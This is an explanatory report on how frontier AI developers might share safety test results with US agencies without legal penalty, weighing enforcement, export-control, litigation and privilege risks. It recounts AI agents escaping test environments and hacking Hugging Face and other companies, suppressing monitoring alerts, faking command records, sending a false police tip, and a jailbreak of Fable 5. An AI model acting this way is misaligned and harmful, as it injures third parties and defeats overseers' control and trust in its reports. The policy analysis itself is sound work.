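# Non-punitive government channels for frontier AI safety test results

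## What the channel would carry and what exists now

A non-punitive channel for AI safety test results lets a company that builds AI models report the findings of its own safety tests to a government agency, under rules that limit the use of those findings to punish the company. The channel would serve frontier developers, the few companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before releasing a model, they test whether it can help someone break into computer networks or build a weapon, whether its safeguards hold, and whether it stays within its instructions. A government has good reason to want these findings early, but a developer's lawyers have reason not to share them, because a record of a failed safeguard could be used as evidence against the company.

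In the United States, the most likely recipient is a small testing center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The center began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as FedScoop noted in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It cannot itself fine, sue, prosecute or license companies. Developers already let it test their models under voluntary agreements. But as of early December 2026, no federal agency appears to have published rules that let developers submit their own test results and know in advance what the government may do with them.

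### What counts as a test result

A test result is anything a developer finds in its own safety testing of a model, including scores, records of runs and safeguard failures. Capability scores are the simplest kind. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the data company Scale AI built with CAISSI, has 600 questions with both harmless and harmful applications. FedScoop reported that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, and that they were right about half the time, with the best scoring roughly 67%. A developer that tested its own unreleased model on the same questions would get the same kind of result.

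Scores of this kind are a proxy for what testers call uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. There is still no agreed way to measure it. On November 24, 2026, NIST asked for public comment on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred term for AI). Until developers use a common method, one company's uplift figure will be hard to compare with another's.

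Safeguard failures are distinct from capability, since a model may be capable of something dangerous but refuse to do it. The failure rate measures how often the model complies. In Scale's tests, the models often answered a question even after identifying it as potentially dual-use. The rate also depends on how hard the testers tried to get past the safeguards, so it means little without a record of their attempts.

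The channel would also carry records of agents acting outside their limits. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, and its logs may show it doing something nobody asked for. This happened in the summer of 2026. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

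In a hypothetical case, Developer A finds four weeks before release that its model's safeguards fail in 6 of 20 attempts at a cyberattack task. In one attempt, the test agent also entered another company's server.

Six failures in 20 attempts is a rate of 30%, but the underlying rate is uncertain with so few attempts. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52% (Wilson's method, assuming independent attempts). Developer A's engineers would know this, but a prosecutor or plaintiff's lawyer who obtained the report could quote the 30% and omit the interval.

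### Who tests, and who tells whom

People who discuss "sharing safety results with the government" often mean different activities, and the legal position differs with each.

When the government tests a model itself, the developer supplies access and the agency's staff produce the findings, so the developer may learn of a problem from the agency. Nearly everything CAISI has announced so far is this kind of testing.

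A non-punitive channel is meant to carry evidence that a developer created and the government could not easily recreate: early versions of the model, failed attempts, internal logs, and engineers' notes on what they tried next. Government testing doesn't replace this evidence, because an agency with a few weeks of access to a finished model will not see what happened during training.

Incident reporting concerns events that affect someone outside the test. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, speakers at a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants said that investigators struggle to reproduce incidents because AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions. Participants also recommended common formats for incident reports. Benchmark scores have both problems to a lesser degree, since the developer can run the test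 again.

Developer A's 6 failures in 20 attempts are only a test result. The entry into the other company's server is both a test result and an incident with a victim, which may have legal claims and customers to notify. A channel designed only for benchmark scores would leave Developer A unsure how to report the server entry, the most important part of its findings. State laws and the EU's AI Act also impose compulsory reporting duties, which a voluntary channel cannot remove.

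### What "non-punitive" promises

A non-punitive rule is narrower than it sounds, because it applies to the report and does not change whether the conduct described in it was lawful. If the entry into the server broke a law, Developer A's report to NIST does not change that. The rule can stop particular people from using the report in particular ways, and each of those uses needs its own provision.

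| Rule | What it does | Developer A's report |
|---|---|---|
| Use bar | Forbids authorities to base enforcement on the report | A regulator cannot cite the 6 failures in a penalty case |
| Disclosure bar | Keeps the report from the public, including under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law under which anyone may request federal records | A newspaper's request for the report fails |
| Evidentiary privilege | Keeps the report out of discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) or out of evidence in court | The owner of the server cannot use the report in its lawsuit |
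| Liability shield | Blocks lawsuits over a protected act, such as the sharing of a report | Nobody can sue Developer A for having sent the report, though the owner can still sue over the entry |

A channel may have one of these rules and lack the rest. Even a use bar can leave room for what lawyers call derivative use. For example, an official could read the report, learn which server the agent entered, ask the server's owner for its logs, and build a case on the logs alone, without citing the report. Preventing this requires either a ban on derivative use or an information barrier, meaning rules that stop reports from passing from the receiving body to enforcement or political offices.

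Reporting to NIST does not by itself protect a developer from enforcement, even though NIST cannot prosecute anyone. Other authorities keep their powers whoever holds the report, and the holder can pass it on unless a law or a binding agreement forbids it. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI, also houses the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that on June 12, 2026, the department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and so removed them from public access. The Center for American Progress is an advocacy group hostile to the administration, and it does not trace the controls to anything CAISSI found. The episode still shows that the department that would receive Developer A's report can take a model off the market.

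The AI Action Plan, the White House's July 2025 strategy document, also directed regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The instruction is sensible from the government's side, but for a developer deciding what to write down and send, it means that an evaluation held by a body without enforcement powers may reach one that has them.

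### From compulsory reports to voluntary access

The federal government once required developers to report their test results. President Biden's order of October 30, 2023, which the policy archive AGORA lists as *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct industry for national defense. Section 4.2(a) required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies developing the largest models report the results of their red-team testing on an ongoing basis and describe the steps they had taken to meet safety objectives. The order defined red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often by adversarial methods.

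NIST was to write guidance on how to conduct such tests. Until it did, companies had to include any red-team results they had on four subjects: lowering the barrier to biological weapons, discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The interim threshold covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. If Developer A's model had exceeded the threshold, its 6 failures in 20 would very probably have been reportable under software vulnerabilities, and its agent's excursion perhaps under real or virtual events.

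The 2023 order covered the right material, the developer's own findings. But it compelled disclosure, and the reporting clause itself placed no limit on what the government could do with the results. A developer had good reason to comply but little reason to volunteer more than the clause required. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, within hours of returning to office, according to O'Brien's report for the Associated Press. No general federal duty to report red-team results has replaced it.

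Alongside the duty, the AI Safety Institute made voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it announced on August 29, 2024 in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company's memorandum of understanding set the terms on which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The announcement contains no commitment by either company to turn over its own test results, but it does include joint research on how to evaluate risks, which would be difficult to do without some exchange.

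The track continued after the change of administration. On May 5, 2026, the center, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 deals to fit the new administration's priorities. The arrangement then included all the major American frontier developers.

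Several details in the May announcement bear on confidentiality. Developers frequently give the center versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see the models' underlying capabilities. Evaluators from across government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security. The agreements allow testing in classified settings and "support information-sharing". These arrangements improve testing, but by design they also spread knowledge of a model's weaknesses beyond an agency with no power to punish. The announcement does not specify whether the agreements restrict what visiting evaluators may share with their own agencies.

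Within a week, the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website. Reuters could not obtain an explanation (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026), and the text now circulates in press-wire copies. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, and its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

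### Executive Order 14409, read closely

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that now sets the policy context for a reporting channel. The Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it deals with defending government computer systems. Sections 3, 4 and 5 matter for a reporting channel, and they are in tension with one another.

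Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models cross it. By the same deadline, officials had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to covered models, and help choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early. NIST's director is consulted on setting this up but has no named role in deciding which models are covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray called the choice of the NSA over a civilian body significant, and pointed out that developers may not know beforehand whether their models meet the threshold, because it is classified.

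The framework was to make the government's access subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and "intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". The word "use" could cover a requirement that officials use what they learn only for security assessment, and never for enforcement. It could equally mean only that officials may not copy or exploit the developer's technology, and nothing in the order obliges the framework's drafters to adopt the broader reading. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, another law firm's note to clients, treated the listed requirements as critical for developers who want to prevent further dissemination, including through public disclosure requests.

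The framework's terms protect access to covered frontier models, but section 3 does not mention a developer's own test results. If Developer A emailed the government its log of the 20 attempts, no term in the order would clearly apply, although the terms would govern any access it gave the government to the model itself. The threshold also concerns only cyber capability, so section 3 would not cover a developer whose model was mediocre at hacking but had a worrying result in biology.

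The window may also have closed already. It runs for up to 30 days before the planned release to trusted partners, who get the model before the public does. Developer A made its discovery four weeks before release, which would be too late if "release" here means public release and the partners already have the model.

In section 4, by contrast, the President directed the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing federal criminal laws, including the main computer-intrusion statute (18 U.S.C. 1030), against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The section expressly covers using AI agents to obtain data unlawfully when someone then uses the data for a criminal or unlawful purpose. The drafters presumably had hackers in mind, since the heading is "Protection Against Criminal Actors", but "anyone" is broad, and the section makes no exception for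 a developer whose agent strayed during a safety test, or for one that came forward under section 3. Developer A could argue that it did not "utilize" AI for an illegal entry it never intended, and it might well win. Ropes & Gray described liability for agents' behavior as an area of increasing focus, complicated by the Supreme Court's narrow reading of the statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

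Under section 5(c), the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce against the United States, its agencies or its officials. A developer therefore could not sue on the basis of the order if the government broke its word and confidential material reached a regulator. The regulator could also go on using its ordinary powers, because section 5(a) preserves the authority that other laws give to executive departments. A separately signed agreement might give the developer firmer legal ground, depending on its wording. Section 3(c) rules out reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, but this concerns permission to release a model and does not restrict the use of what the developer disclosed.

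Critics have also attacked the order for telling the public too little. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objected that participating companies would presumably learn how their models scored while the public would not, and that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress. Her complaint is compatible with the developers' worry, because results withheld from the public can still be available to prosecutors.

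### What has come out since August

On August 3, 2026, a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete by its deadline. The same day, Rozen reported that the administration had finalized the voluntary cybersecurity tests, and that the official had not immediately provided details, including how results would be reported. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so observers had expected to read it. The official replied that unclassified material need not go to everyone. A day later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and several smaller companies went to Washington to review the framework. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) described the version they reviewed as the current draft but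 could not establish whether it was final.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the documents under FOIA in August and sued on September 1. The group argued that the administration had not disclosed the framework's contents, the companies involved, or its legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

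The refusal came with an index of the withheld records, dated October 30, which is the most informative thing the government has released about the framework. According to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, the index lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, all withheld in full. One is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, and 28 are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. For the framework itself, the government claimed FOIA exemptions for national security, internal deliberations, and material protected by another statute, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The national-security claim is a little surprising after the official's remark in August. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

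The refusal gives a developer some evidence that this administration will resist public requests for material from the program. That is a disclosure bar of sorts, but it depends on the government's present inclination. The refusal gives no evidence about whether the seven pages contain a use bar. A company that took part in the August meetings may know, but a smaller developer deciding whether to join, or a legislator deciding whether a statute is needed, has no way to find out.

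Later documents address the question indirectly. In September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on December 3 that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors would monitor model safety and presumably produce new test results. None of the milestones in CNA's report involves passing the findings to an agency.

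The nearest thing to a published route is a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued in October for incidents during AI training and evaluation. They cover agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine an operator's controls, which closely matches Developer A's server entry. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists recommended steps that include shutting down the behavior, confirming containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government. The article mentions no limit on what the government may do with the notice. The 6 safeguard failures seem to fall outside the practices because no agent escaped anything.

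## List what a developer risks by handing over results

A developer that files a safety report with NIST loses control over that copy, but most of the people who might use the report against the developer can already demand the original. A grand jury, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a state attorney general and an injured plaintiff can all use subpoenas or similar tools, so withholding the report from NIST offers limited protection. Sharing mostly makes discovery earlier and more likely, because an official who has read the report knows that it exists and what to ask for. A few risks arise only from sharing.

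| Who could use the result | Main power | Route if the developer shares nothing | What sharing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal prosecutors | Criminal charges | A victim's complaint, then a subpoena or search warrant | A lead, and liability for deliberate falsehoods in the report |
| FTC | Suits over unfair or deceptive practices | A civil investigative demand, the agency's form of subpoena | Earlier notice of a gap between public claims and tests |
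| State attorneys general | Consumer-protection and public-nuisance suits | A state subpoena | Notice, if the report leaves NIST |
| Export-control officials | License requirements that can take a model off the market | The government's own tests, or a tip | A finding already inside the Commerce Department |
| Congress | Committee subpoenas, public hearings | A letter or subpoena to the company | A second holder to ask |
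| Shareholders | Suits over misleading statements or poor oversight | Discovery, or a demand to inspect company records | A dated sign that managers knew |
| Injured plaintiffs | Damages | Discovery | The same dated sign, and possible loss of legal privilege |
| Competitors | FOIA requests | None | The whole risk |

### Computer intrusion and false statements

The server entry is the riskier half of Developer A's report because the test result is evidence of a possible crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law, makes it an offense to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Nine days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach, the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) wrote that a human who knowingly did the same would commit a crime, but that the question is harder when an autonomous agent does it. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer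 and Smerconish, 2026) raised the same problem about the intrusions by Anthropic's models.

A prosecutor's main difficulty would be proving intent. Most criminal statutes require proof that the defendant knew the facts that made the conduct criminal, as an article in Just Security explains. A company's guilt depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, according to a Mondaq analysis of AI agents and criminal intent, and an AI system has no intent in the legal sense. Even the CFAA's offense of recklessly causing damage requires intentional access. If Developer A's engineers honestly believed that their test environment was sealed, a prosecutor would have trouble finding anyone who intended the access.

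Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the CFAA, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program in 1988 that disabled thousands of computers, and a jury convicted him under the CFAA. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he meant to access the computers, but not that he meant to damage them. However, Morris designed his program to enter other people's machines, while OpenAI says its agents were meant to stay in an isolated environment. This difference weakens the comparison, unless someone at OpenAI knew the agents would not stay there.

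That defense weakens each time someone records an escape. If Developer A's engineers record on Monday that an agent left the test environment, and repeat the test on Tuesday with the same setup, the Monday record is evidence of what they knew. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher found evidence that OpenAI's agents had compromised two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as May 13, two months before the main breach. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, "some early signals" should have triggered an earlier response. A missed signal doesn't prove that a developer knew about a problem, but an internal report about the signal would come much closer to proving it.

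Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it detected the intrusion, according to the legal news site Above the Law, so prosecutors did not need a report from OpenAI to learn of the breach. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice what its agent was doing until after the FBI had been notified. No federal charge against a developer over these breaches appears to have become public by early December 2026, although Executive Order 14409 makes AI-enabled intrusion a prosecution priority.

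If the server's owner has noticed nothing, Developer A may be in a worse position to share than OpenAI was, because its report to NIST could be the first lead any investigator gets. Sharing adds most to the risk of prosecution in this situation, which is also when the owner most needs to hear about the entry.

Sharing results also creates a criminal risk. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, it is a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency, or to conceal a material fact from it by a trick or scheme. The maximum sentence is ordinarily five years in prison. The statute covers voluntary statements, whether they are made to NIST or the FBI. Suppose Developer A's engineers really made 40 attempts at the cyberattack task, discarded 20 because the safeguards failed in most of them, and reported the rest as "6 of 20". The count would be correct for the 20 attempts reported,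 but the report could still be criminal if the engineers meant to mislead. An honest mistake would not be a crime under the statute, but a cautious lawyer will still prefer a short report to a full one because each added sentence might turn out to be wrong.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. For a deception case, it would compare what a developer told the public with what its tests found. If Developer A advertised its model as safe against cyber misuse, the 6 failures in 20 would be useful evidence, even though it isn't illegal for a safeguard to fail a test. The server entry fits better in an unfairness case, on the theory that the company failed to take reasonable precautions. For a first violation, the agency usually obtains an order governing future conduct, and a company that breaks the order faces fines.

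On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on October 14 and planned to send more to third parties, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, which cited Axios. If those third parties include outside evaluators, the FTC could get a developer's test results from them.

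Each FTC demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. An agency would need both marketing materials and safeguard records to build a deception case. The FTC also reportedly intends to make senior executives testify under oath. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) notes that, as of October 1, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

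The incidents continued while the FTC investigated. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that in October Anthropic's models tried to access sites at several levels of government, and one sent a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the FTC obtained or needed test results from NIST.

### State attorneys general

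The states moved faster than the federal government. On August 3, fifteen Republican attorneys general told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve evidence of the Hugging Face breach, according to *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026). *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported that their demand covered the notes the agent had left itself on escaping its controls. A researcher would want this kind of material in a safety report, and OpenAI's lawyers must now treat it as evidence. After such a letter, deleting test logs can lead to court sanctions, or to obstruction charges if the person deleting them meant to impede an investigation.

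California went further. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He sued on November 16. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the state brought claims for unfair competition and public nuisance and sought penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant.

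In its lawsuit, the state used OpenAI's own disclosure against it. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's lawyers wrote that OpenAI had "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. They presented the number as a sign that the known attacks might be only a small part of the total. They also faulted OpenAI for refusing to provide detailed information about all the incidents.

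IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 cases are company-reported losses of control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In his public statement, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" and left out the qualifications attached to the original count, which covered a mix of events.

Publishing results carries a similar risk. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that Bonta also cited OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

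The California case is the closest public example of a government using a developer's disclosure in an allegation against that developer, but it is a poor test of a non-punitive channel. OpenAI made its admission to an enforcement office that was already investigating it, apparently without any promise about how the office would use the number. The case does show how a state would use such a number if it got out of NIST.

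Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, before the Hugging Face breach, over harms allegedly linked to ChatGPT. The counts include negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, with civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. Internal test results would be obvious evidence for a claim like this. Florida later asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

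### Export controls and the Fable 5 directive

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can require a license before a company exports a technology. Giving a foreign national access to the technology inside the United States can also count as an export, called a deemed export. For a model with users in many countries, a sudden license requirement has much the same effect as a recall.

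Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 worldwide on June 9, 2026, with safeguards against some cybersecurity and biology requests. In the weeks before launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations had helped test those safeguards for thousands of hours in total. On June 12, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the directive as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model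 on national security grounds.

Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards. The company said the jailbreak involved asking Fable 5 to read a specific codebase and fix any software flaws. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic complied but disagreed, arguing that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases.

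The government's public account is much less detailed. It said it had identified potential vulnerabilities that could allow misuse, according to the German broadcaster DW. On June 26, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected organizations. In a letter dated June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" for either model (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Lutnick wrote on X that the department had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic also added safeguards that blocked some cybersecurity queries and sent them to a less capable model.

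No public account traces the directive to results that Anthropic filed with CAISSI, so the case does not show that telling the government about a safeguard failure gets a model banned. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, whose founder sits on Amazon's board, attributes the finding to researchers at Amazon. If anything, the case shows that silence would not have protected Anthropic, since an outsider found the weakness within three days of release.

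Developer A should still take the case seriously, because its 6 safeguard failures are the same kind of finding that reportedly led to the directive, and NIST is part of the department that issued it. Developer A would also have limited ability to challenge such a directive in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from ordinary judicial review of agency action. A Lawfare article repeats legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that export controls already work as a "de facto kill switch" for frontier models, with serious due-process problems. The server entry matters less here, except that it shows what the model can do.

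### Congress, competitors and shareholders

A congressional committee can compel documents and testimony from a developer and make them public, though Congress cannot fine the developer. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate homeland security subcommittee, opened an investigation into OpenAI on September 9 and asked for documents by October 1. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that much of his six-page letter drew on an assessment that OpenAI had let outsiders make. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research had spent six days at the company. They reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack, and that roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained faked records of the commands an agent had run.

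Hawley used both the findings and the gaps in the review. He objected that the reviewers could not query the main model involved and that OpenAI had redacted important details. He also wrote that OpenAI knew of the agents' behavior and let the evaluations continue, although METR had not determined when the company became aware of it. OpenAI probably gained some credibility by letting the reviewers in, but it also gave hostile readers an organized list of questions to ask.

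If Developer A sends its report to NIST, a congressional committee can ask NIST for it. The exemptions that let an agency refuse a FOIA request do not authorize it to withhold information from Congress. A senator who obtained the report could read it aloud on the Senate floor, and the Constitution would protect the senator from a lawsuit for doing so.

The risk from competitors comes entirely from sharing, because FOIA covers a report held by NIST but not a private company's own files. A rival would learn little from the bare figure of 6 in 20. It would learn much more about how the safeguards work from the log of what the testers typed, which would also help attackers. FOIA exempts confidential commercial information, but the agency first decides what qualifies, and the developer may have to sue to stop a release.

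Shareholders can sue if a company misled them about something important to its value. The federal securities-fraud rule covers sales of private shares as well as listed ones. If Developer A told investors that its safeguards were strong a week after recording the 6 failures, shareholders would want that record as evidence. They could also accuse the directors of ignoring a red flag, and the server entry is a clearer warning than the test scores. The company's own documents are enough for either claim, so a report to NIST mainly makes it harder for executives to argue that the findings never left the engineering team.

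### How a record of known danger strengthens a negligence claim

A person who sues a developer for negligence must show that it owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. Much of the argument is about whether the harm was foreseeable. Test records let the plaintiff argue that the developer knew of the danger, rather than only that a careful developer should have known. They can also support punitive damages, which many states allow when a defendant consciously disregarded a serious risk.

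Judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula in 1947. A precaution is worth taking, and omitting it is negligent, if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Juries rarely do this calculation, but it shows why a measured failure rate is useful to both sides.

Suppose a stronger safeguard would have cost Developer A $200,000, a successful attack would cause $5 million in damage, and there was a 10% chance that anyone would attempt one. With a failure rate of 30%, the expected loss is 0.10 × 0.30 × $5 million = $150,000, less than the cost of the safeguard. At 52%, the top of the confidence interval, the expected loss is $260,000, and leaving the safeguard out looks negligent. The plaintiff's expert would add that attackers try more than once. Over five independent attempts, the chance of at least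 one failure is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, which raises the expected loss to roughly $416,000. All three figures are based on the same 20 test runs, so the lawyers would argue about the assumptions.

The owner of the server has a more direct claim because the entry has already happened. It can sue for negligence. It can also sue under the CFAA, usually if it lost at least $5,000 within a year. However, the act bars civil suits for the negligent design of software, which Developer A could cite in its defense. Whether the entry was foreseeable would depend on what earlier test runs had shown. California makes a similar argument in its complaint, where it accuses OpenAI of testing models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment.

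Records can also help a defendant, because a file that shows a failure, a fix and a successful retest is good evidence of reasonable care. The damaging file shows a failure dated before release and no fix. Developer A has four weeks to decide which kind of file it will have, and this matters more to a later jury than whether NIST received a copy.

### Losing legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. The work-product rule protects material that lawyers and their helpers prepare because they expect litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. Developer A's log of 20 attempts is therefore probably not privileged, since engineers made it during routine testing, but a lawyer's memo on whether the server entry broke the law is almost certainly privileged.

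Routing an investigation through a law firm does not necessarily make all of it privileged. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give plaintiffs a security firm's report on a data breach, even though outside lawyers had directed the work. The court found that the bank would have commissioned a substantially similar report for business reasons anyway. A developer that routinely investigates every agent escape would face the same argument.

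If Developer A attaches its lawyer's memo to the report for NIST, it risks losing the memo's privilege against everyone, including the owner of the server. Some companies have argued for "selective waiver", which would let them show a document to the government and still withhold it from private plaintiffs. The Eighth Circuit accepted this in 1978, but most other federal appeals courts have rejected it, sometimes even where the government had promised confidentiality. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(a), the loss can extend to undisclosed documents on the same subject if the disclosure was intentional and fairness requires considering them together with the memo.

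Work-product protection is a little harder to lose. Courts generally treat it as lost only when the document goes to an adversary, or to someone likely to pass it to one. NIST has no power to sue or prosecute Developer A, so it looks much less like an adversary than the FTC does. But if NIST may freely forward the report to the Justice Department, a plaintiff can describe NIST as a conduit. The discovery risk extends beyond privileged material. Ropes & Gray warned clients that someone might later subpoena data they share with the cybersecurity clearinghouse created by Executive Order 14409.

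### Tests that may be unlawful in themselves

Some tests can break the law even if every agent stays inside its test environment. To find out whether an image model will produce child sexual abuse material, a tester has to ask for it, and a model fails the test by producing it. Federal law prohibits possessing computer-generated images of this kind if they are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. The law has no general exception for safety testing, so a tester could commit one offense by saving the image and another by sending it to NIST as evidence. Developers can avoid the problem by, for example, checking separately whether a model produces sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children, but this gives them only an indirect estimate of the danger.

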